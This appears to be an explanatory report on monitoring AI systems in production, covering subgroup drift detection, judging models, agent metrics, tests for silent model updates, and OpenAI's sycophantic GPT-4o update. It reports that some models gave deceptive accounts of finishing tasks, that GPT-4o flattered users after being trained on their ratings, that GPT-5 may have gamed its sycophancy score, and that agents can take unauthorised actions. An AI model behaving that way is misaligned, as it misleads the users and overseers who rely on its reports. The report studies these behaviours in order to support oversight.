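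A second test on the squared differences detects erratic results. An essay-marking system might mark non-native speakers too low, or mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. The average mark would reveal only the first fault. In simulations, Debelak found a satisfactory rate of false positives. However, trees have a weakness because they test one attribute at a time. At the agency, neither app use nor language looks unusual on its own after two days, so the tree would not make the first split it needs to reach the affected group. With the 5% significance level divided among five attributes, making that split would typically take five or six days.

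### Finding the groups that changed most

Most slice finders compare each group with everyone else at a single point in time. They could report group B's long-standing 54% approval rate every day and rank it above a smaller but new problem. DriftInspector, introduced in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024), compares each group with its own past instead. It lists every group that makes up at least 1% of the training data, calculates each group's accuracy in a reference window and a current window, and divides the change by its standard error. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any group.

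Researchers tested DriftInspector on census data with 192,099 overlapping groups. Each window held about 4,000 cases, as many as the agency receives in two days. In half of the experiments, they chose a group and reversed correct answers within it to imitate concept drift. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of these changes and raised false alarms in 1.6% of the experiments without a change. The most accurate of seven detectors that tracked only overall performance missed 25.3% of the changes. When the affected group made up at least a tenth of the data, most methods detected nearly every change.

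Giobergia and colleagues chose the threshold of 5 by experiment, but it is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction would give for 192,099 groups, which helps explain the low rate of false alarms. Finding the exact group was harder. In one experiment on photographs of faces, the group they had altered ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were subgroups of it. The experiments also used plentiful labels, but the agency could apply the same calculation to approvals, which don't require labels.

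Labeling is most of the work when the agency compares accuracy across groups. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) describes a method for finding the least accurate group with as few labels as possible. The method measures accuracy in a few groups, then predicts it for the rest and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It chooses the next group to label by how far that group's accuracy is expected to fall below the lowest found so far. On census data, it found the worst group after about 100 accuracy measurements, many fewer than random or exhaustive search needed.

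This would still require too many reviews for the agency. Fixing all five attributes gives 1,024 groups, so reviewing 100 files from each would take 102,400 reviews. Measuring only 100 groups would take 10,000 reviews, or 500 days at 20 a day. The method also looks for the group with the lowest accuracy, which may have been the lowest for years. To look for a decline, the agency would have to use the method on each group's change in accuracy instead.

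Dolin and colleagues state that goal directly for hospitals. They want to find the group $G$ with the largest fall in performance among groups of at least $r$ patients:

$$\max_{G:\,|G| \ge r} \left(M_0(G) - M_1(G)\right),$$

where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are performance before and after release. They present this as an open problem and have not tested a solution. They also suggest testing whether the combined distribution of patients' characteristics and correct predictions has changed. Such a test can detect a local decline while average accuracy stays the same, but someone still has to find the patients affected.

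### Minimum size and false discoveries

A minimum group size removes many comparisons. SliceLine requires at least 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, and *AutoSlicer* (2022) stops subdividing groups that fall below a set minimum. For the agency's two-day window, SliceLine's rule requires at least 40 applications per group. If applicants are spread evenly across the attribute values, about 820 of the 3,124 groups meet that minimum.

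Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a large minimum size and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. But testing 820 groups at the 5% level would still produce about 41 false findings, so the agency also needs a correction. A Bonferroni correction for 820 groups requires a difference of 4.0 standard errors, only slightly less than the 4.3 required for all 3,124. A minimum size also excludes small groups that may be badly harmed. The agency can search again using a month of applications, when even a group defined by all five attributes would have about 59.

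The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. The agency would sort its 820 p-values from smallest to largest. For a 10% limit, it would find the last p-value that is no larger than its position in the list times $0.10/820$, then report that group and every group before it. The threshold is 0.00012 for the smallest p-value and 0.0024 for the 20th.

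Overlapping groups make that 10% misleading. Of the 3,124 groups, 125 consist entirely of second-language app users, such as those at the northern office or those under 30. If 100 findings included 90 of these groups and ten false alarms, the agency would meet its 10% limit even though the 90 all reflected a single fault. It should therefore merge overlapping findings before counting them.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing*, which works even when the number of tests isn't known in advance. The method starts with a small allowance of false-alarm probability, uses up some on each test, and regains some with each discovery. Slice Finder tests large, simple groups first and uses a large share of the allowance on them. On census data, Chung and colleagues found this method slightly more accurate than the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections.

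### Confirmation on fresh data

Even when a search finds a real problem, it tends to overestimate its size. Suppose the approval rate in a group of 80 has truly fallen by 15 points. The observed fall has to be about 24 points to pass the limit of 4.3 standard errors, so the search will report the group only when chance has made the fall look much bigger. Zhang and Neill saw this effect when they searched one half of several datasets and checked the findings on the other half, where the bias went in the same direction but was smaller.

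The agency can fix the group's definition and test it on the next two days of applications. Because the new test covers one group, it needs no correction for the thousands of groups in the original search. If the search reported ten groups, the agency would correct for ten tests. Of the 156 false findings from an uncorrected search, about eight would still be significant in a second test at the 5% level, so a fresh test works best after a corrected search.

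Splitting the same two days into random halves would be faster, but any temporary disturbance would appear in both halves. Later data also show whether the problem has lasted, but another 24 second-language app users would lose an approval during the two-day wait. Caseworkers could prevent much of this harm by reviewing the group's 28 daily refusals by hand.

Once the agency has confirmed a group, it can give the group its own chart. *KAISEN* uses CUSUM charts in this way to track error-rate gaps between known groups of patients, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

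### Offices, devices and suppliers

A search can find only groups that the recorded attributes describe. Automatically grouping similar cases avoids the need to choose attributes, but in Chung and colleagues' experiments, the resulting groups were hard to interpret and often had no unusual errors. The agency should therefore record technical details such as the server, software version and supplier of income data, alongside age and household type. It should also treat a blank field as a separate value, because a broken data feed may affect only applications with missing data.

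These details can make a fault easy to find. If one of the agency's ten servers refuses all 200 of its applications in a day, its approval rate is 17 standard errors below normal. Adding the server as a sixth attribute with ten values increases the number of groups from 3,124 to 34,374, but raises the Bonferroni limit only from 4.3 to 4.8 standard errors.

A technical fault can also cause a disparity between demographic groups. Suppose three-quarters of the approvals lost through the phone app would have gone to people in group B. The group would lose nine approvals a day, and its approval rate would fall from 54% to 49.5%. A monitor that compared only named groups would eventually show the widening gap, but a search that included device and language would point to the app.

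## What changes when the output is text or a series of actions?

Suppose the agency also rents a language model to answer applicants' written questions, and this assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day. Its answers have no approval rate to track, and comparing their wording can mislead because a one-word change can reverse the advice, while very different wordings can be equally good. Before the agency can chart the answers, it has to turn each one into a number or a category, which always loses some information.

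| Measure | What the agency records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of questions the assistant declines to answer | Confident wrong answers |
| Length | Median number of words | Worse advice of the same length |
| Language | Share of answers in the applicant's language | Fluent answers about the wrong benefit |
| Topic | Share of conversations about appeals, payments and so on | Changes in quality within a topic |
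| Format errors | Share of answers without a valid form number | A valid number for the wrong form |
| Judge score | Share of answers that another model marks as wrong | Mistakes that both models make |
| Embedding distance | How far the answers' meaning has moved | A missing "not" |

The charts used for approval rates work for most of these. If the assistant normally refuses 5% of questions, the three-sigma limits for one day are about 3.5% and 6.5%. But a search for phrases such as "I can't help" misses an answer that politely changes the subject, so the agency would need a model trained to recognise refusals, and that model would also make mistakes.

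A *text embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. For the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.04. The agency can average the embeddings of a day's answers and chart their distance from the reference average. "You can appeal" and "you cannot appeal" may lie close together, however, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. And if the agency changes its embedding model, it has to recompute the reference with the new one.

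All these measures also move when applicants ask about different things. To hold the questions constant, the agency can store 500 of them and send them again after each update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes measuring the share of stored requests whose type of outcome changes:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right],$$

where $g(x)$ might be "answer", "refuse" or "pass to a caseworker". A change is not necessarily a fault, but it identifies requests that someone should read. The statistic misses a changed answer of the same type, so the agency would have to score correctness too.

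Some outputs change without any update because language models generate text partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two measurements in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At those rates, 14 to 35 of the agency's 500 outcomes would differ between two runs of the same version. The agency can find its own figure by sending the questions to the old version twice.

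### Judging models as instruments

A *judging model* is a language model that reads a question and an answer and gives a score or a verdict. Its raw count of errors needs correcting, as in the audit of the scoring tool's decisions, and the agency can correct it using the judging model's own error rates.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of correct ones. If it flags 13.5% of a day's answers, the corrected error rate is

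$$\frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 10\%.$$

Now suppose an update to the judge raises its false-flag rate to 8%. It flags 16.2% of the same answers, and the old correction gives an error rate of 13.2%. The chart would show the assistant getting worse even though only the judge had changed.

A fixed reference set can reveal this. The agency stores 1,000 answers, of which caseworkers found 900 correct and 100 wrong, and runs the judge on them every week. After the update, false flags rise from about 45 to 72.

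The size of the reference set limits how precise the correction can be. With 1,000 stored answers, uncertainty about the judge's two error rates adds about 0.85 points of standard error to the estimate. Chance variation adds 0.9 points to a daily estimate but only 0.16 to a monthly one, while the 0.85 points stay the same for both. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on today's answers as on the stored ones. New topics or a new writing style can break that assumption, so caseworkers have to keep checking a random sample of recent answers.

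Those human checks contain errors too. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people agreed with the judging model on 75% of factual claims, and staff who inspected the disagreements found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. An agreement rate alone also describes a judge poorly. If 10% of answers are wrong, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time.

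Some evidence suggests that rented judges drift in practice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the model's identifier and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. A software fault could also produce exact zeros in every run, so this one case is suggestive but not conclusive.

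*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that scores for presidential actions from four of the chatbot set-ups it tracked moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average over 25 days. Their scores mostly differed from other models' scores on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. These chatbots could search the web, and an election was weeks away, so the news may explain some of the movement. A judge that has to give comparable scores from month to month should not have web access unless the task requires it.

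### Measures for agents

An *agent* is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, usually by calling other programs, known as tools. The agency's assistant might look up a file, request a missing payslip and book an appointment. Naveed and colleagues list problems that a monitor can miss if it checks only the final answer: loops, unnecessary or invalid tool calls, partly finished tasks, and unsafe actions that led to a correct result.

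The agency would record the share of tasks completed, the number of steps, the share of tool calls that fail, and the cost per completed task. Failures accumulate over steps, as they do over services that depend on one another. If any failure ruins a ten-step task, an agent whose steps each work 99% of the time completes about 90% of its tasks, and at 98% it completes about 82%. But if the agent retries failed steps, the completion rate may barely change, and the fault shows up as more steps and a higher cost.

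Percentiles are as useful for step counts as for response times. A system might run 200 tasks a day that normally take ten steps each. If ten of them start to loop until a 100-step limit stops them, the average rises only to 14.5 steps, but the 99th percentile jumps to 100.

The agent's own report is not a reliable measure of completion. In OpenAI's tests from August 2025, described in GPT-5's system card, the older model o3 gave deceptive responses in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome and 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools. The newer gpt-5-thinking did so in 17% and 11%, respectively. The agency should count an appointment as booked only when it appears in the calendar. It also has to count unauthorised actions separately, since an agent can complete a task by opening a file it had no reason to read.

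### Detecting a change in a rented model

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their most quoted result, reported by VentureBeat, GPT-4's success rate at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 improved. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from the same year, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It reported that on 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". On a test with equal numbers of each, either version would score about 50%. The original study had also marked code as worse when the model added explanatory text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. Zou told Scientific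 American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

The critics accepted that behaviour had changed, and that such changes can break a product even if the model is just as capable. The lesson for the agency is to include questions with different correct answers in its stored set. If every applicant in the set were entitled, an assistant that had started telling everyone to apply would get a perfect score.

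Those two versions had different names, so nobody needed a test to learn that the model had changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers disclose in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented identifiers that customers can use to stay on one version. Only two published a central list of which version each general name refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. Six had terms of use that restrict benchmarking or may discourage outside tests.

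A fixed model identifier may not guarantee fixed behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a Claude model's answers in June and August under an identifier that its provider documents as fixed. One component of the model's bias had halved while a related one stayed the same. A combined score could have hidden the change. The provider may have changed the software that runs the model rather than the model itself.

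Statistical tests can detect such changes from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculate

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{service}} + \overline{k}_{\text{reference}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}}.$$

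The first two terms are the average number of positions at which two answers from the same source match, and the last is twice the average for answers from different sources. If answers match at 12 of 50 positions within each source but at only 9 between them, the distance is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the sources are identical, the distance averages zero. Shuffling the answers between the two sources shows how large the distance gets by chance.

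With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed models and models with hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then used it to check 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per check. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models, some by more than an entirely different model's answers would have.

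Newer methods use much shorter answers:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token. They use the log probabilities that some services return, which show how likely the model considered each possible token, and test whether the averages have moved.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the answer itself. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to vary becomes constant.
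- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of options such as numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, and a chi-square test compares the choices with stored ones.

The first two papers report the AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

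| Method | Requirement | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Longer text samples | Under $1 per check | 77% median, for compression and watermarks |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of services returned | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.92 for small changes |
| Near-tied prompts | Suitable prompts, found on up to 78% of services | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.90 for small changes |
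| Choice questions | 5,000 stored reference answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

These results come from different tasks. Miao and colleagues replaced one model with another, a large change, while the benchmark behind the two AUC figures includes changes as small as one step of further training. On an early version of that benchmark, model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.67 and would have cost $146 a year.

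The methods have also found suspected changes in live services. Log-probability tracking found 37 across 189 services in more than four months, or 0.86 per service per year. Two providers told the researchers they could not share details, and two others did not reply. Tests with near-tied prompts found eight across 53 services in 23 days. One matched a host's public notice that it had started redirecting requests to a different model. Most of the others have no confirmed explanation, so these counts do not show how often the methods are right.

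An alarm does not reveal the cause. Miao and colleagues changed a model's instructions but not the model itself, for example by asking for lowercase answers, and the test raised an alarm in at least 99% of these checks for one DeepSeek model. A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that the test covers only the evaluated samples. A dishonest reseller could recognise test questions and send them to the real model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids recognisable patterns of questions, but it requires an authentic copy of the model, which customers of closed models cannot run.

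Each day, the agency could run a test that uses few resources, with alarm limits strict enough to account for repeated testing, and use its 500 stored questions only on days when that test raises an alarm.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

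Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared ratings, preferences and usage. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. People who enjoy flattery may do both, so the model's flattery could improve these measures.

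The warnings came from expert testers who had talked with the model at length, some of whom told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although it was researching related problems. It decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, the company had identified the risk but had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable A/B test.

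OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about the model's absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version was a doubtful baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company restored. A monitor that compared new answers with March's would have treated that version's milder flattery as normal.

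Afterwards, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also began measuring sycophancy in real use. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, released in August 2025. In a random sample from early A/B tests, it found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

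OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the model may have learned to improve its score without becoming less sycophantic. Checks by people or by an unrelated judge would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's monitoring of conversations had also been narrow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators had looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not psychological distress. OpenAI later began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In October 2025, OpenAI released another update and reported that it had reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

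Problems this rare are hard to measure with a judging model. Even if the judge caught 90% of the affected users and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 others, about 61% of its flags would be false. A small change in the false-flag rate would then look like a large change in users' mental health.

### Summaries that protect privacy

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. Reading conversations would help, but they often contain private details about people's illnesses, debts and marriages. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's engineers when they investigated poor answers in 2025.

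Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, is meant to show patterns of use without exposing individual conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Staff can browse the remaining groups, such as people asking how to appeal a decision, and see how large each group is.

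This can reveal uses that nobody thought to count, but its main limit as a monitor is that the minimum group size hides rare problems. About 40 of the agency's 2,000 daily applicants use the phone app in the second language. If the minimum were 50, a fault affecting only them would not appear in a daily summary, though it might in a weekly one.

The groups can also change from one run to the next. If "appeals" splits into "appeal deadlines" and "appeal forms", each new group is smaller, even though just as many people are asking about appeals. To chart topics over time, the agency would have to keep the same list of categories and assign every conversation to one of them. Errors in the descriptions carry through to the totals, and a description of what people asked may not show whether the answer was right. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because an unusual combination of circumstances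 can still identify someone.

### Comparing answers when the user's group is unknown

The assistant often has no information about who is asking. The agency can compare answers using the information it does have, such as the language of the question, the device or the topic, and look for changes within combinations of these. It could also guess a person's group from their name or way of writing, but wrong guesses make real differences between groups harder to detect, as they do for approval rates.

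A paired test avoids guessing. The agency writes 500 questions in two versions that differ only in a cue, such as a name common in group B, and sends both to the assistant. Suppose it recommends applying in these cases:

| | Recommended with group B's cue | Not recommended with group B's cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended with the other cue** | 330 | 45 |
| **Not recommended with the other cue** | 25 | 100 |

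The assistant recommends applying for 75% of the questions with the other cue and 71% with group B's. Only the 70 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. If the cue made no difference, these pairs would split about evenly. They split 45 to 25, which is 2.4 standard errors from an even split. With two separate sets of 500 questions and the same rates, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, because the questions would vary too. Sending identical questions twice would show how many of the 70 differences come from the model's randomness.

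The test measures only the effect of the cue, not how well the assistant serves group B in practice. A name may suggest income or age as well as ethnicity, and most applicants never mention their name. Members of group B may also ask more often about irregular work, a topic the assistant might handle badly for everyone. To detect the resulting gap, the agency needs real conversations from volunteers who state their group.

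The judge's errors can create a false gap between languages. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong in both languages and the judge catches 90% of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of correct answers in the main language and 12% in the second. It will flag 13.5% of all answers in the main language and 19.8% in the second, even though the assistant is equally accurate in both. The agency therefore has to measure and correct for the judge's error rates separately in each language.

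## What tooling does near-real-time oversight need?

Every monitor described so far relies on records that the agency has to make when the tool decides, because it often cannot reconstruct them afterwards. Take the faulty update to the agency's phone app, which garbles incomes when people fill in the form in the country's second language. Suppose it goes out on Monday 2 March. At 10:14 the next morning, an applicant uses the app in that language and types an annual income of 14,000. The tool receives 41,000, gives the application a score of 0.31 and refuses it. A usable record of that decision eventually contains at least these fields:

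| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | 20417 | Links later entries to this decision and prevents double counting |
| Time of decision | 3 March, 10:14:07 | Puts the case in the right window |
| Model version | 4.2 | Separates the effects of updates |
| Cut-off version | 7 (cut-off 0.50) | Shows which rule turned the score into a decision |
| Score | 0.31 | Feeds the monitors of confidence scores |
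| Tool's decision | Refused | Feeds the approval rate |
| Human override | Approved by a caseworker, 5 March | Shows where people disagree with the tool |
| Group code | Stored elsewhere under the same identifier | Allows comparisons between groups |
| Label | Entitled, 7 April, random audit | Measures accuracy |

The agency should also keep both the form and the values the tool received. Without both, nobody could see that 14,000 had become 41,000. It also needs to record the device and the form's language so it can search for affected groups.

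The software should record the tool's decision and the caseworker's in separate fields. Suppose a fault makes the tool approve 60 fewer people a day, and caseworkers reverse 60 more refusals. The share of applicants who finally receive the benefit stays the same, so a monitor that tracks only the final decision misses the fault. For the same reason, the software should add the caseworker's approval as a new entry instead of overwriting the refusal. Staff can then reproduce the figures the monitor had on an earlier date, such as 3 March.

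### Scheduled and streaming computation

A *scheduled* monitor runs at fixed times, such as every night, over the records that have accumulated. A *streaming* monitor updates its figures as each record arrives. Naveed and colleagues found that real-time monitoring dominates for generative AI, where software may have to block a bad answer before the user sees it, while scheduled monitoring is more prominent for older kinds of model. They treat neither as more mature, because the right choice depends on how fast evidence arrives and how severe a failure would be. The agency could count timeouts and empty responses as they happen and compute approval rates for groups overnight.

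Some records arrive late. Suppose the tool handles 2,000 applications a day and approves 60% of them on both Monday and Tuesday. One office loses its connection and sends 200 of Monday's records after midnight, and the tool approved 70% of those. At midnight the monitor has only 1,800 records for Monday, with an approval rate of 58.9%. If it counts records by arrival time, it will show 2,200 applications for Tuesday and a rate of 60.9%. The monitor should assign each record to the day of the decision and wait for late records. Engineers call the point at which it stops waiting a *watermark*. The agency could publish a provisional figure at midnight and a final one at six in the morning.

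At 2,000 records a day, the agency can keep and search all of them. A company that scores billions of items may store compact summaries instead. BigDATAwire (2022) describes whylogs, an open-source library that creates statistical "fingerprints" of data with a technique called sketching, which Yahoo developed for web logs. In a simple version, each server counts how many scores fall into each of 100 narrow bands. Adding the servers' counts gives the distribution for the whole company, from which a monitor can compute the PSI and approximate the KS statistic. Medians can't be combined this way, because the average of ten servers' medians is generally not the overall median.

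Summaries only help with questions that someone planned for. For example, separate summaries by device and by language would hide the app's fault, which affects only one combination of device and language.

### Labels, access and retention

The label for the application of 3 March arrives on 7 April. By then the provider may have installed model version 4.3. The software has to use the case identifier to match the label to the original decision and the version that made it. If it counted labels by the month they arrived, the first month of accuracy figures after an update would describe the previous version.

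The record should also state where each label came from. Suppose the tool was right on 72.5% of 400 randomly audited files and 40% of 100 files from appeals. Pooling them gives an accuracy of 66%. If more people appealed, measured accuracy would fall further even though the tool hadn't changed.

Group codes need stricter protection than scores. The agency can keep them in a separate database that caseworkers and the provider cannot open. The monitoring software links the codes to decisions and releases only totals. It should also suppress very small totals. If a report shows that an office had one applicant from group B yesterday and refused them, it discloses that person's result. Naveed and colleagues found ten sources that described privacy and data governance as a difficulty, partly because sending records to an outside monitoring service can breach an organisation's own policies.

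Seasonal comparisons require at least a year of records, and the labels for the latest cases take another month to arrive. After that, the agency could delete the individual records and keep only daily counts, unless the law requires it to keep those records longer.

### The number of cases limits the speed

Suppose that all 2,000 applications arrive during an eight-hour working day. The agency then receives 250 an hour, and 25 of them come from group B. For an approval rate $p$ to change by $d$ and reach three standard errors, the monitor needs about

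$$n = \frac{9\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. Computing the rate more often does not reduce this number.

| Change in approval rate | Cases needed | Cases an hour | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, from 60% to 50% | 216 | 250 | 52 minutes |
| Everyone, from 60% to 59% | 21,600 | 250 | 11 days |
| Second-language app users, from 60% to 30% | 24 | 5 | 5 hours |
| Group B, from 54% to 44% | 224 | 25 | 9 hours |
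| Group B at one office, from 54% to 44% | 224 | 1.25 | 22 days |

Checking more often can even delay an alarm. In one hour, the standard error of group B's approval rate is ten percentage points, so a ten-point fall looks like ordinary variation. An hourly chart with three-sigma limits would raise an alarm only at six or fewer approvals out of 25. At the new rate of 44%, that happens about once in 31 hours, or four working days, whereas the daily chart needs two or three days. An hourly CUSUM chart would avoid this delay because it accumulates evidence from one hour to the next, but it would still need more than a day.

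Streaming is worthwhile for failures that affect nearly every case in the part of the system where they occur. If one of the ten servers starts refusing everyone, it produces 15 refusals in a row within 36 minutes. When the tool works normally, a run that long happens only about once in two years across all ten servers.

### Kinds of tools

**Service metrics** cover speed, errors and load. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026) describes a dashboard for models that customers run on Amazon's cloud. It shows time to first token, delay between tokens, queue length and processor use, none of which would change if the app garbled incomes.

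**Data validation** tools check inputs before they reach the model. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation learns a *schema*, a description of the expected fields and values, and reports data that doesn't match it. Such a tool would probably catch the feed that sent monthly incomes, because typical values would drop to a twelfth of their usual size. It could easily miss the app's fault, since 41,000 is a normal income.

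**Drift libraries** compute the distances and tests described earlier. Evidently and NannyML are open-source examples. NannyML also estimates a model's performance without labels, according to Silicon Canals, and works on tabular data like the agency's.

**Tracing** follows one request through every system that handles it. The web form, income database, model and decision record all use the same identifier for the request, and each logs when it started and finished. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for these records, so tools from different companies can read them. CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* describes Arize AX, a product that uses OpenTelemetry to show how an AI agent called its tools and where delays or errors occurred. At the agency, a trace that included field values would show the income changing between the form and the model.

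**Hosted platforms** combine several of these functions with dashboards and alerts, and the vendor runs them.

Naveed and colleagues' review from November 2026 lists 60 tools: 22 open-source tools, 24 commercial hosted platforms, four cloud provider services, four in-house company systems and six research prototypes. The review divides an AI system into five layers: data preparation, model predictions, agent steps, servers, and the application where people use the results. No tool covers all five, but Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise each cover four.

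The missing fifth layer may not matter to every buyer. Only systems built on generative AI have an agent layer, so the agency's scoring tool has four layers to monitor. The inventory also relies heavily on vendors' websites and leaves out products whose terms restrict research use. But gaps in monitoring make faults harder to trace. Locating a fault among connected components was the most common difficulty in the review, mentioned by 31 of its 94 sources. The agency will probably need several tools, so the shared case identifier matters more than the choice of dashboard.

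### Products that have closed or changed hands

Several products in the inventory have closed, restricted new sales or changed owners. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announced that the service would stop accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features and suggests combining open-source software with its other products. SageMaker Clarify, which checks models for bias, closed to new customers on the same day, according to a list by the IT company Classmethod (2026). These are two of the inventory's four cloud services. Google Cloud says a third, Vertex AI, is moving into Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

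Smaller companies have changed even more. WhyLabs, the start-up behind whylogs, released its platform as open-source software in January 2025 and gave customers of the hosted version until 9 March. GeekWire reports that Apple acquired the company, which has discontinued operations. Users can still run the public code themselves. Soda, a data-quality company, bought NannyML in June 2025 (Elakhrass and Masschelein, *A New Chapter for Data Quality Starts Now*). Helicone, a language-model monitoring service, went into maintenance mode after a sale in March 2026 but still receives updates and bug fixes (Gottdank, 2026, *Helicone Joins Mintlify*).

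Larger vendors are also buying the remaining specialists. Cisco acquired Galileo in April 2026, TechTarget reports, and Snowflake announced plans to buy Observe. In August, Dynatrace announced plans to buy Arize. That deal would put two of the five broadest tools under one owner.

An agency should therefore plan for having to change tools. If it keeps its own log in an open format, along with the written definition of each monitor, it can move to another product without losing its reference period. If the vendor has the only copy of the log, the agency might have just a few weeks to export it, as WhyLabs' customers did.

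### LinkedIn's AlerTiger

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AlerTiger*, describe a monitor that the professional network LinkedIn had used on most of its AI models for over a year. The system works in four steps:

1. While a model runs, the servers send records of its inputs and scores to a central store. Once a day, a scheduled job computes statistics for each input and for the scores, such as the average and the share of values that are neither missing nor a default.
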